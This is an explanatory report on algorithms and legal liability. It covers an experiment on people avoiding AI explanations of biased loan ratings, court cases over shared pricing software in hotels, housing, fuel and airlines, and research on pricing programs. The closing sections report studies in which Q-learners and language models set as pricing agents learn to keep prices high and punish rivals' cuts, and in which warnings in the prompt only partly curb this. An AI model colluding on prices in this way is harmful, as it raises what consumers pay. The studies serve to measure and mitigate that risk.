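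Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender. They reviewed pairs of unemployed applicants who each wanted $10,000 for living expenses. An AI system rated one applicant's chance of default at under 10% and the other's at over 90%. The participant could follow the system and approve only the safer loan, or override it and approve both. Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), the plan registered before the experiment, states that the applicants were real and that a participant's answers would decide their loans if that participant was randomly selected.

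Chan randomly assigned participants to receive either a fixed $0.50 bonus or a $1.00 bonus if the loan was repaid. Most participants could then choose whether to see an explanation of the rating, though some first had to choose whether to see the rating itself. The fullest explanation used SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, and showed that the system had counted an applicant's race and gender as signs of risk. Chan also varied what participants expected to find by hinting to some that the system might use financial factors and to others that it might use demographic ones.

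About 80% of participants asked for the risk rating but only about 45% asked for the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment asked for the rating more often than those on fixed pay, but were 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, as Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* reports. The gap in avoidance was about 10 points in a version that drew attention to checking the system for fairness.

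The gap shrank when Chan described the explanation as purely financial. It also almost disappeared when Chan replaced the applicants' race and gender with an irrelevant detail, whether their phone number was odd or even. If the participants with a repayment bonus had just been in more of a hurry, they should have skipped these explanations more often too. These results are therefore the best evidence that the participants with a bonus were avoiding what they might learn about discrimination.

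Participants had a reason to avoid the explanations, because seeing them changed decisions. Those who saw that race and gender had raised the predicted risk were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two applicants equally. For participants who earned a bonus if the loan was repaid, equal treatment meant backing a loan the system expected to fail. Participants who never looked could follow the system's advice and probably earn the bonus without knowingly acting on an applicant's race.

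The effect is moderate, however. More than half of participants skipped the explanation, and the repayment bonus accounts for only nine or ten percentage points of that. Chan's second experiment suggests an innocent reason for some of the remaining avoidance. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in employment had caused a "high risk" rating. They were then told that the applicant had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, since a rating based on the gap would now look too harsh. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan walked them through the reasoning. A manager who turns down a tool for explaining a model may likewise have misjudged its value, and a court would have to rule this out before treating the refusal as a sign of bad faith.

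Chan also measured how people judge others who choose to remain ignorant. Participants could give up a little of their own money to cut the bonus of a loan officer who had followed the biased recommendation. They cut the earnings of officers with a repayment bonus by 13.3%, and the penalties were 51% higher for officers who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender mattered. Avoiding this information may therefore protect a person's self-image better than it protects them from a jury, at least if the jury learns that they could have looked.

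### From avoiding guilt to avoiding liability

Chan's result applies most directly to individual employees. Many have bonuses that depend on results, and a loan officer or product manager can skip an explanation without being told to. If enough of them do, the company will have no record of why its model rejects people, although nobody decided against keeping one. That opacity would be deliberate, even if no single person maintained it for a legal advantage.

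Some evidence suggests that people inside organisations also feel less responsible when AI is involved. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing an AI system, participants who had a choice about what to do divided responsibility among themselves, the system and its developer. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) describes a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers presented the AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors in its work, and the share of accountability they personally accepted fell by 9 percentage points. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describing what appears to be the same study, reports that most differences between the groups were not statistically significant, with a clear exception among managers whose organisations already had AI "employees".

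It is much harder to infer from these experiments that a company would choose an opaque model to defeat a lawsuit. Even a thin excuse can ease guilt by helping people think better of themselves, but liability depends on what others can prove. A manager who emails a data team to maximise profit and not report back may feel less guilty, but the email would help the plaintiff. The stakes were also small in the die-roll study, where participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying. A large lender might have millions of dollars at risk and lawyers to advise it. Those lawyers could be more calculating than the participants and recommend opacity, or they could insist on explanations because credit law requires reasons for a refusal. The experiments don't show which is more common.

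### Direct evidence of companies' motives

There appears to be no publicly available internal document, testimony or survey in which a company admits choosing an opaque model for legal reasons. This is weak evidence that the practice doesn't exist, since managers have good reason not to write such a document and legal advice is usually confidential. But it means nobody can say how common the practice is.

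The closest evidence concerns whether companies test their models for bias. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 practitioners at 26 organisations for *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*. Nearly all of the practitioners worked for technology companies. Most had no data on race and so could not check whether their systems treated racial groups differently. Some feared that finding discrimination without a plan to fix it would expose the company to lawsuits. One manager described a "balancing test that the lawyers are applying" between the benefits of testing and the risk that the results would surface in litigation. An interviewee in finance said collecting better demographic data could increase the institution's liability.

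These interviews show that legal risk can lead a company to remain ignorant about its own system. However, they concern a model's effects, not the choice between an interpretable model and an opaque one. Only four interviewees worked in legal or policy roles, so much of the evidence is second-hand. Companies also had other reasons for not collecting the data, above all privacy law and fear of bad publicity. Even an arrangement that looks evasive can have a good purpose. At some lenders, a separate compliance team tests models for discrimination and keeps the details from the engineers. One interviewee said this was partly to stop anyone from designing a model to get around the tests.

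A dispute over medical bills shows another way an algorithm can protect a company. MultiPlan sells American health insurers a tool called Data iSight, which recommends how much to pay doctors outside an insurer's network. The Capitol Forum's *Multiplan's 'Independent' Prices Can Be Set by Insurers, Sources Allege* (2022) draws on testimony from a Nevada trial in which emergency doctors sued UnitedHealth, a MultiPlan customer. According to the testimony, UnitedHealth had MultiPlan program a lower limit into the tool, and its payment for one level of emergency care fell from $609.28 to $435.20 in March 2019. UnitedHealth's legal disclosures still described rates from MultiPlan's tools as "independent" and "transparent". MultiPlan has said that doctors appeal less often, and less successfully, when a payment follows its recommendations. It told The Capitol Forum that it stands by its pricing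 methods.

UnitedHealth knew where the lower price came from, so the example involves secrecy rather than a model its own staff couldn't explain. The secrecy ended when executives had to testify. The case still suggests that companies value being able to attribute an unpopular decision to an outside algorithm, which is one advantage of an opaque model.

UnitedHealth seems to have adopted the tool for commercial reasons. The Arizona Attorney General's *Arizona v. MultiPlan Complaint* (2026) accuses MultiPlan and eight insurers of conspiring to hold down payments to doctors. It alleges that MultiPlan won UnitedHealth over by telling the insurer that seven of its top ten competitors already used the tool. If that is right, the tool appealed to UnitedHealth because its rivals got their prices from it too.

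## Shared pricing software and proof of an agreement

Companies that get their prices from the same software vendor, as UnitedHealth and its rivals allegedly did, may never speak to one another. A violation of Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, so customers who suspect price-fixing have to show that the shared use of the software amounted to one. They usually can't see how the program uses each company's data, because the vendor keeps that secret.

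### How a shared pricing tool works

Cendyn, a technology company, sells a set of programs called Rainmaker that recommend room rates to casino hotels. Hotel guests sued over its use in Las Vegas and Atlantic City, and their suits led to the first two federal appeals court rulings on shared pricing software. Judge Bea (2025), in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, and the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026) summarise the guests' account of how it works:

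1. A hotel buys a licence and connects the software to the system that holds its bookings and room rates.
2. That system continuously sends Cendyn the hotel's current prices and occupancy, which competitors can't see.
3. The software combines these figures with other information about supply and demand, such as competitors' advertised rates. The Atlantic City guests allege that it also uses competitors' confidential data.
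4. The software forecasts demand and recommends a rate for each room, with updates several times a day.
5. The rate can load automatically into the hotel's system, and an employee needs special permission to override it.

Competitors' confidential data would matter because they remove uncertainty about what competitors will charge. Suppose two hotels normally charge $200 and both have many empty rooms one Saturday. A manager working alone might cut the rate to $170 to win guests from the other hotel, which would probably cut its own rate in response. Software with access to both hotels' bookings could recommend $200 to each, and either manager could accept, confident that the other would too.

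But better information doesn't always raise prices. The Third Circuit cites a 2019 paper by the economists Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, who found that better demand forecasts make it more tempting for a firm to undercut its rivals when customers are willing to pay high prices.

### Where an agreement could arise

The licence is an agreement only between a hotel and a vendor that does not compete with it. Sending the data comes closer to an agreement among competitors. A hotel would not normally tell its rivals how many rooms it has left. If it gives that information to a vendor knowing that its rivals do the same, and that the vendor will use all their data to make each hotel's recommendations, a court may infer that the hotels share a plan. Accepting the recommendations can also be part of an agreement if the hotels have an understanding that they will all follow them.

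Lawyers call such an arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The vendor is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. If the competitors agreed, the arrangement is price-fixing, which is illegal per se, meaning that the court doesn't ask whether it harmed competition or had benefits. Otherwise, there are only separate contracts with the vendor, and a plaintiff who challenges them must usually satisfy the rule of reason by showing that they restrained competition and did more harm than good.

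Competitors can form the rim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors and named all eight in it. The letter demanded that they impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas that showed the films later. The Supreme Court held that distributors who knew the plan depended on joint action, and went along with it, had joined a conspiracy. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about travel agencies on a shared booking platform in *Eturas* (2016).

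A pricing model's complexity mainly hides how it calculates a recommendation, and competitors take no part in that calculation. Whether there was an agreement depends on what managers knew and committed to when they supplied the data and accepted the results. A model that nobody can explain therefore protects a hotel less than it protects the mortgage lender, because a rejected applicant must prove the lender's reasons. Secrecy helps the hotel more than complexity does, since an outsider can't tell whether one hotel's confidential data affect another's price.

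### Topkins: the agreement came first

Cases are easiest when people agree on prices and then use software to carry out the agreement. David Topkins, an executive at an online seller of posters, agreed in 2015 to plead guilty to fixing prices on Amazon Marketplace between September 2013 and January 2014. According to the Department of Justice's *Former E-Commerce Executive Charged with Price Fixing*, he and his co-conspirators agreed to fix the prices of certain posters, then adopted particular pricing algorithms and wrote code that made the software set prices as agreed.

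Topkins accepted a $20,000 fine and promised to cooperate with the investigation. A British retailer, Trod Ltd., later pleaded guilty to fixing poster prices over the same period, as the Department of Justice's *Online Retailer Pleads Guilty for Fixing Prices of Wall Posters* reports.

Opacity did not help Topkins, because the crime was complete once the sellers agreed, and prosecutors did not need to explain how the software set any particular price. The code was also potential evidence, as Michael Coscia's instructions to his programmer were in the spoofing case. If the sellers had each bought the same pricing tool without discussing it, prosecutors would have had to prove an agreement from how the sellers used it.

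### Gibson: separate licences in Las Vegas

The Las Vegas guests faced that problem when they sued Cendyn and a group of hotel operators on the Strip. One of their two original claims was that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its recommendations. The district court dismissed that claim because the guests had not alleged enough facts to suggest such an agreement, and they abandoned it on appeal. Their remaining claim was that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised room prices.

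In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, affirmed the dismissal. Judge Bea, writing for the court, compared the licences to ordinary sales contracts. The licences required the hotels to pay and Cendyn to supply software, but they did not limit what a hotel could charge or prevent it from using other software. A hotel might accept most recommendations because it trusted them. Charging more is not unlawful in itself, and a hotel that knew its competitors used Cendyn could still choose it independently.

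Judge Bea gave the example of a research firm that tells several hotels that guests like to sleep late after a night in the casino. The hotels might all start charging extra for late check-out, but they would have as much reason to compete as before. The guests who sued had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to make recommendations to another. Sharing data that way would have made the software quite different from the research firm.

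The court said its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential information among the hotels. It also said hotels could be liable for agreeing to follow the software's recommendations, even if those recommendations were not binding. It did not decide whether a company restrains trade by independently giving a vendor binding control over its prices.

The Department of Justice had supported the guests in the appeal. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* describes the institute's unsuccessful request for a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case. On 20 April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the case.

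Secrecy may have helped the hotels, but the ruling does not establish that it did. Lawyers need a reasonable basis for the facts they allege, and the guests had no direct way to find out whether Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. But it is equally possible that Cendyn did not pool the data, and then secrecy hid nothing that would have helped the guests. The guests probably hurt their case more by abandoning their claim of an agreement among the hotels. The complexity of the pricing model did not affect the ruling.

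### Cornish-Adebiyi: the same software in Atlantic City

The Atlantic City guests kept the claim that the Las Vegas guests had dropped, alleging that several casino hotels used Cendyn's software to fix prices, starting no later than June 2018. A district court in New Jersey dismissed their suit in September 2024, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived it on 29 July 2026. The ruling concerned only the complaint and does not establish that the hotels fixed prices.

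The guests allege that the hotels accepted 90% of the software's recommendations. Employees were supposed to override a recommendation only in times of "need and extreme circumstances", and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often its employees did so. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' occupancy allegedly fell 8% while their room revenue rose about 22%. Average daily rates rose about $15 to $60, depending on the hotel. In 2022 the hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them.

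Similar price rises are only parallel conduct, which can occur without an agreement. The guests also needed plus factors, which are further facts that let a court infer an agreement. They alleged that the hotels had a motive to collude because they had struggled with debt and weak cash flow since the 2008 recession and faced little threat from new entrants. The court acknowledged that a motive proves little in a market with few sellers, who can keep prices high merely by watching one another.

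The court gave more weight to the hotels' apparent disregard for their own interests. Unlike an ordinary hotel, a casino hotel with empty rooms loses gambling revenue as well as room revenue, so it has a particularly strong reason to cut its rates unless it knows that its rivals won't. The court wrote that keeping rates high in these conditions supports an inference of collusion and that "we can think of no other explanation".

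The remaining plus factors were signs of a common plan. The guests allege that the hotels met at industry events, exchanged confidential data through the software and knew that their competitors used it. They also allege that the hotels abruptly stopped keeping rooms cheap to attract gamblers. A former Cendyn vice president had urged hotels to avoid the "race to the bottom" that comes with fierce competition.

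The figures are less conclusive than the court suggests. Hard Rock opened in 2018, and its occupancy mostly rose while occupancy at the other hotels fell, so some of the guests they lost may have gone there. That would not explain why the other hotels raised their rates, but Hard Rock's prices showed no clear trend even though it allegedly used the same software. General inflation between 2019 and 2022 was about 14%, which accounts for more than half of the 25% rise. The 90% figure comes from Cendyn, which had a commercial reason to say that its customers trusted the software.

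State reports cited by the court also suggest an innocent explanation. Gambling fell from about 72% of the industry's revenue in 2017 to about 55% in 2019, while rooms rose from 11% to 19%. A hotel that earned more of its money from rooms might reasonably have worried less about filling them with gamblers. But the higher room prices may have caused part of this shift. The guests will need the hotels' internal records to show which explanation is right.

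The hotels also argued that they had adopted the software at different times over fourteen years, which suggested that they had not coordinated the decision. The court replied that the alleged conspiracy was their continuous use of the software from 2018, not their decisions to buy it. A pricing program can also change over time, so the opportunity to collude may have arisen long after the first hotel signed up.

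### What the Atlantic City plaintiffs had to explain

The New Jersey judge had faulted the guests for never saying unambiguously that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data. *Third Circuit Revives Pricing Algorithm Collusion Claims Against Casino Hotel Owners* (Kully and Kadoura, 2026) quotes the judge's criticism that the guests had used "linguistic equivocation" to imply it. The Third Circuit read the same complaint differently and considered it enough that the guests had alleged the software processed each hotel's confidential data "along with" its competitors' data.

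The Third Circuit also held that the guests did not have to explain in detail how the software allowed information to be exchanged. It wrote that requiring this was "tantamount to expecting Plaintiffs to explain how Cendyn's proprietary software works" before they had access to the evidence. The software's secrecy had helped the hotels in the district court, where the missing detail contributed to the dismissal. It no longer helped them on appeal, but the suit was delayed for the 22 months between the two rulings.

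The guests still had to allege pooling. Kully and Kadoura see an emerging consensus that plaintiffs can proceed if they allege that the vendor pooled competitors' confidential data and used them in its recommendations, and otherwise lose. They think the Third Circuit kept this requirement but made it easier to meet, partly by relying on general concerns about pricing algorithms that the guests had not raised in their complaint.

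The Third Circuit returned the case to the district court (A&O Shearman, *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels*, 2026). If the case reaches discovery, Cendyn's engineers can testify about which data the software uses. An expert with a working copy could change one hotel's occupancy data and see whether the price recommended to another hotel changes.

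This test would miss data that Cendyn used only to train the model. To detect the influence of that data, the expert might have to retrain the model without one hotel's records and compare the results, which is expensive and may be impossible if nobody kept the original data. Technical complexity could therefore help the defendants more later in the case than it did at the start. But it would mainly make it harder to tell how much the pooled data affected prices, since records and testimony could still show that Cendyn pooled the data.

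### How far the two rulings conflict

Lawyers disagree about whether the two appeals courts have contradicted each other. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict that could lead to Supreme Court review. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes the decisions as largely reconcilable because the plaintiffs made different claims and alleged different facts.

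| Issue | Las Vegas (Ninth Circuit, 2025) | Atlantic City (Third Circuit, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim on appeal | Separate licences with Cendyn raised prices | The hotels agreed with one another through Cendyn |
| Confidential data | No allegation that one hotel's data affected another's recommendations | Allegation that the software used all the hotels' data together |
| Power to override | The licences left hotels free to set their own prices | Frequent acceptance and obstacles to overriding support an inference of agreement |
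| Higher rates despite lower occupancy | Consistent with ordinary profit-seeking | Against a casino hotel's interest unless its rivals do the same |

Arnold & Porter has the better argument about the legal rules. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with one another, and it said that pooled confidential data might change its analysis. Both courts accept that an agreement among competitors to follow recommendations can be price fixing even if they are free to reject those recommendations. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the Ninth Circuit described such an agreement as a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the claim the guests had abandoned.

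The Third Circuit's reasoning is much harder to reconcile with the Nevada district court's dismissal of that abandoned claim. The New Jersey judge had relied on the Nevada decision, and the Third Circuit rejected the same reasoning when it reversed her. The appeals courts also viewed the hotels' change of strategy differently. Judge Bea saw nothing anticompetitive in a hotel giving up occupancy for profit, at least without an agreement, whereas the Third Circuit treated similar behaviour as evidence of an agreement.

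A direct conflict would arise only if the Ninth Circuit dismissed a hub-and-spoke claim that alleged pooled data and similar plus factors. Until then, the same software can lead to different results mainly because plaintiffs describe it differently and some judges read those descriptions more generously than others.

### The case for the defendants

The Atlantic City hotels told the Third Circuit that there is no problem with businesses separately choosing the same service, according to Law360's *Karen Cornish-Adebiyi, et al v. Caesars Entertainment Inc, et al*. Competitors routinely share accountants, consultants and suppliers. If using a popular product made companies conspirators, a company would have to avoid the best software once its rivals had bought it. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations would break the law by using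 the same pricing formulas in Excel.

The Third Circuit agreed that courts should not condemn an entire industry for using the same software, but it thought the spreadsheet comparison left out the most important allegations. Two stations with identical spreadsheets do not see each other's confidential figures. The guests allege that Cendyn collected such figures from hotels covering most of the market and used them to recommend prices to all those hotels. The court quoted Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission. She argued that if "a guy named Bob" couldn't collect confidential pricing strategies from every company in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably couldn't either.

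The defence is strongest when a tool uses only public data and the customer's own records. It is weaker when a company supplies information it would never give a competitor directly. Even then, a hotel might send its occupancy figures to a vendor to get a better forecast, as it sends its accounts to a tax adviser, without knowing that they will affect a rival's price. It is therefore crucial whether the hotel knew that the vendor pooled its customers' data, and the Atlantic City guests allege that every hotel did.

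This gives a company a reason not to ask its vendor how the software works. Arnold & Porter nonetheless advises clients to find out whether a tool uses competitors' confidential data before they adopt it. A manager who asks and gets an honest answer can avoid a risky product, but can no longer claim ignorance. Vendors also have a commercial reason to volunteer the answer, because access to data about the whole market is a selling point. Their brochures and sales calls can then be evidence of what customers knew.

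### RealPage and Yardi

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In October 2022, plaintiffs filed a lawsuit over this software, the first to allege collusion by algorithm. The landlords argued that each of them had merely bought a licence, but in 2023 a federal court in Tennessee refused to dismiss the case. Kully and Kadoura report that the court found the "most persuasive evidence of horizontal agreement" to be that each landlord had given RealPage confidential data, knowing that the company required the same from competitors and would use all of it to recommend rents.

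The court called this a "simple undisputed fact", so secrecy about the pooling did not protect the landlords. The software's complexity did not protect them either, because the inference of an agreement depended on the exchange of data, and nobody had to explain why the program had recommended a particular rent. Unlike the plaintiffs in the Las Vegas case, these plaintiffs could say where the data went, which was the decisive difference.

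The Department of Justice sued RealPage separately and announced a settlement in November 2025 that restricts the company's use of confidential data. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing or agree to pay damages. Rico (2025) reports in *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software* that the company maintained its past use of aggregated, anonymised data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. More than two dozen property managers also reached settlements. Greystar, the largest American landlord, agreed to pay $50m to renters in a class action and $7m to nine states.

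These payments show that the landlords considered the legal risk serious, but not that they had agreed to fix rents. A company may settle to avoid the cost of a trial or the possibility of triple damages. Secrecy is also a poor defence at this stage, because a company may have to pay for a settlement to keep its pricing records out of court.

In a similar suit, *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, renters alleged in federal court in Washington state that landlords used Yardi's rent-setting software to compile confidential data and calculate inflated rents. In 2024 the court allowed the claim to proceed under the per se rule, as Arnold & Porter notes. Under that rule, if the renters prove the agreement, they will not also have to prove that it harmed competition.

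As in the RealPage case, an allegation of pooled data was enough to overcome the argument that landlords had bought the software independently. The allegation still has to be tested against evidence. Bershteyn, Kreiner and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*, report that Yardi and its co-defendants won a separate California case, *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, because the software did not mix competitors' confidential data. Their law firm has represented Caesars and Greystar, but the example still supports the view that a vendor with an innocent product may benefit from opening its software to inspection. If the vendor keeps the software secret, a court will assume at the outset that plausible allegations are true.

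### Fuel and airline prices

Plaintiffs have since used the same theory in other industries. In June 2026 drivers filed a proposed class action in California against fuel retailers including BP, Marathon, 7-Eleven and Walmart. According to Koenig's *Marathon, BP Accused Of Using Algorithm To Fix Gas Prices* (2026), they allege that the retailers gave confidential data and control of their pricing to Kalibrate, a fuel-pricing system. MLex's *Gas stations accused of algorithmic collusion to raise prices in California* (2026) reports the claim that the retailers accepted Kalibrate's "invitation to collude", which recalls the cinema operator's letter in *Interstate Circuit*.

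The drivers allege that the software raised petrol prices by as much as 22 cents a gallon and diesel prices by as much as 33 cents, Insurance Journal (2026) reports. They estimate that each extra cent costs Californians about $134m a year. Their suit is among the first to rely on a 2025 California law on shared pricing algorithms.

The small size of the alleged group could weaken the drivers' case. The defendants operate more than 1,700 stations, about 10% of the state's total, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims AI helped drive up California gas prices*. In Atlantic City, by contrast, the software allegedly coordinated prices for most of the market. Californian drivers could buy fuel from the other 90% of stations if those charged competitive prices. But people usually choose among stations close to home or work, and the defendants may hold a much larger share in some neighbourhoods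 than statewide.

In another 2026 suit, two ticket buyers accuse Delta, United, American, Alaska, JetBlue and Southwest of keeping air fares high by sharing confidential information about their dynamic pricing. The airlines allegedly shared it through a data hub that the Airline Tariff Publishing Company had redesigned, according to Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange*.

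The airline hub allegedly passes information among competitors, whereas Cendyn and RealPage also recommend prices. Each airline could therefore set its fares with its own model, and even if nobody could explain how that model worked, this would not rebut the allegation that the airlines shared information. The ticket buyers would need to show what information the airlines sent through the hub, who received it, and that the exchange was part of an agreement to keep fares high.

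## Pricing systems that learn to avoid competition on their own

The hotels, landlords and airlines in the cases above allegedly shared a vendor or a data hub. An agreement is harder to prove when competitors share neither. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each owner buys a different pricing program from a different company and sets it only to maximise profit. The owners never speak and the programs exchange no messages, but each program receives the other station's posted price. A few months later, both stations charge well above the competitive price.

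Economists call this tacit collusion, meaning that sellers keep prices above the competitive level by adjusting to each other, without an agreement. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), the Supreme Court described it as "not in itself unlawful". The law tolerates it partly because a court can hardly order a seller to ignore its rivals' prices, and partly because people find tacit collusion difficult to sustain, so permitting it does little harm. The second reason weakens if software can sustain it reliably.

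### How a program learns to punish price cuts

Much of the research uses Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats the ones that pay. The program keeps a table. Each row is a situation, here the prices that both stations charged in the last period, and each column is a price the program could charge now. Each cell holds an estimate of the total future profit from charging that price in that situation. In every period, the program goes through four steps:

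1. It finds the row that matches the last period's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes it picks a price at random to gather information.
3. It records its profit and the rival's new price.
4. It updates the cell it has just used.

The update follows this formula:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next row)

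The learning rate, α, is the weight given to new information. The discount factor, δ, is the weight given to future profit.

The δ term allows punishment to develop. Suppose one station's program cuts its price at random and wins extra customers for a day. If the other program cuts its price too, the first program ends up in a row where both prices are low and profits are poor. This lowers its estimate for cutting the price, so it cuts less often. The other program's table changes in the same way. After many rounds, both programs may charge high prices and respond to any cut with a temporary cut of their own, although nobody wrote a rule telling them to.

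Anyone with a Q-learner's table can look up what the program would do in every situation, so the program is not strictly a black box. But its owner does not know in advance which strategy it will learn.

### The founding experiment

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, measured how far such programs collude with a profit-gain index:

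index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what each firm earns when the firms set prices only once and neither could earn more by changing its price alone. Monopoly profit is what each earns if a single owner sets both prices. In a test described below, two firms using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned an average of 27.19 each, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. The index is (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29), or 0.43, which means the firms captured 43% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought them.

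Calvano and colleagues had two Q-learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market where each product cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. They measured profits on an index from 0 (the competitive level) to 1 (the monopoly level). Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of random experimentation, the average index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In the combination they studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

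The researchers also tested whether prices were high only because the programs had failed to learn how to compete. They forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and the other program cut its own price in the next period. In one example, the second program dropped its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, regardless of the size of the first cut. Prices usually recovered within five to seven periods, and the original cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could respond to a cut, prices fell close to the competitive level.

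The main weakness of the experiment is its time scale. In a typical setting, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years if a petrol station changed its price every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, and a company could train its program in a simulation before using it. But a program trained against one rival does not immediately collude with another. When Calvano and colleagues gave each trained program a new opponent, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

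### Language models as pricing agents

A company can use a large language model to set prices without first training it for the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learners with two copies of GPT-4 and ran the market for 300 periods at a time. Each copy received its costs, its own recent sales and profits, both firms' recent prices, and its notes from the previous period. The prompt set the highest long-run profit as the goal. It did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the rival was also software.

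The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both prompts produced prices above the competitive level. The first produced near-monopoly profits, while the second led to an average price of about 1.69 and an index of about 0.55. A lawyer reviewing either prompt would probably find nothing objectionable.

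GPT-4 often wrote in its notes about avoiding a price war. A model's stated reasons may not drive its choices, so the researchers tested whether the notes affected prices. They rewound the runs to earlier periods and replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly mark-up over cost. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by a similar amount.

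The evidence of punishment is weaker than it was for Q-learners. With the first prompt, a 10-cent cut by one firm was associated with a cut of about one cent by the other in the next period. With the second prompt, the other firm's cut was about a fifth of a cent. These are averages from ordinary play, with no forced price cuts, so they may understate how strongly the models would respond to a deliberate cut.

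The size of the effect also depends on the model. Fish and colleagues repeated the first prompt with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and obtained the index of 0.43 calculated above. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.1. With the first prompt, prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the second prompt, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. Adding a warning to the prompts reduced the high prices but did not eliminate them, so a company that tells its model not to collude can't assume the instruction will work.

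### Markets with different models

These experiments mostly gave both firms the same software, which may make coordination easier because each program faces a copy of itself. Competing companies often differ in their software, data and goals.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that several such differences weaken collusion. Two copies of a DeepSeek model, both told to value future profit, raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one copy cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one could not see its rival's past prices. Against a Q-learner, it was 2% to 8%. The increase also depended on the number of sellers, and was 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. A difference in model size had almost no effect. A large and a small model together raised prices by 21%, with the small one following the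 large one's lead.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested models from four providers in markets with four firms. Lee used each provider's cheapest model and set its reasoning to the minimum, so stronger models might behave differently. The last column below shows, for the models in each mixture, the average index in markets where all firms used the same model.

| Models in the market | Profit-gain index | Average of the same-model markets |
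|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 0.40 |

In most of the runs behind GPT's negative figure, prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove away so many customers that profits fell. The figure therefore does not mean that customers got low prices.

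Mixed markets averaged an index of 0.31 and same-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one model from each provider was much more competitive than the average same-model market, but none of the individual differences was statistically significant once Lee corrected for having tested seven mixtures. Lee also describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as identical pairs.

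Keppo and colleagues found larger effects mainly when they changed the programs' goals, the data available to them or how they learned. Lee changed only which company's language model each firm used. A petrol station therefore does little to prevent collusion by buying its model from a different provider than its rival. Collusion is less likely if the two stations' programs have different goals or access to different data. Since real competitors often differ in several of these ways at once, experiments with identical firms probably overstate the risk.

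### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024). Lee reports that in local markets with two competing stations, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had raised margins through better forecasting or lower costs, a station should have benefited even when its competitor had not adopted it. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition between the stations.

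The researchers could not observe when a station adopted the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. They also did not know which program a station used, so some pairs of stations may have bought from the same vendor. The study is good evidence that pricing software can raise margins, but it can't establish that separate programs learned to collude on their own.

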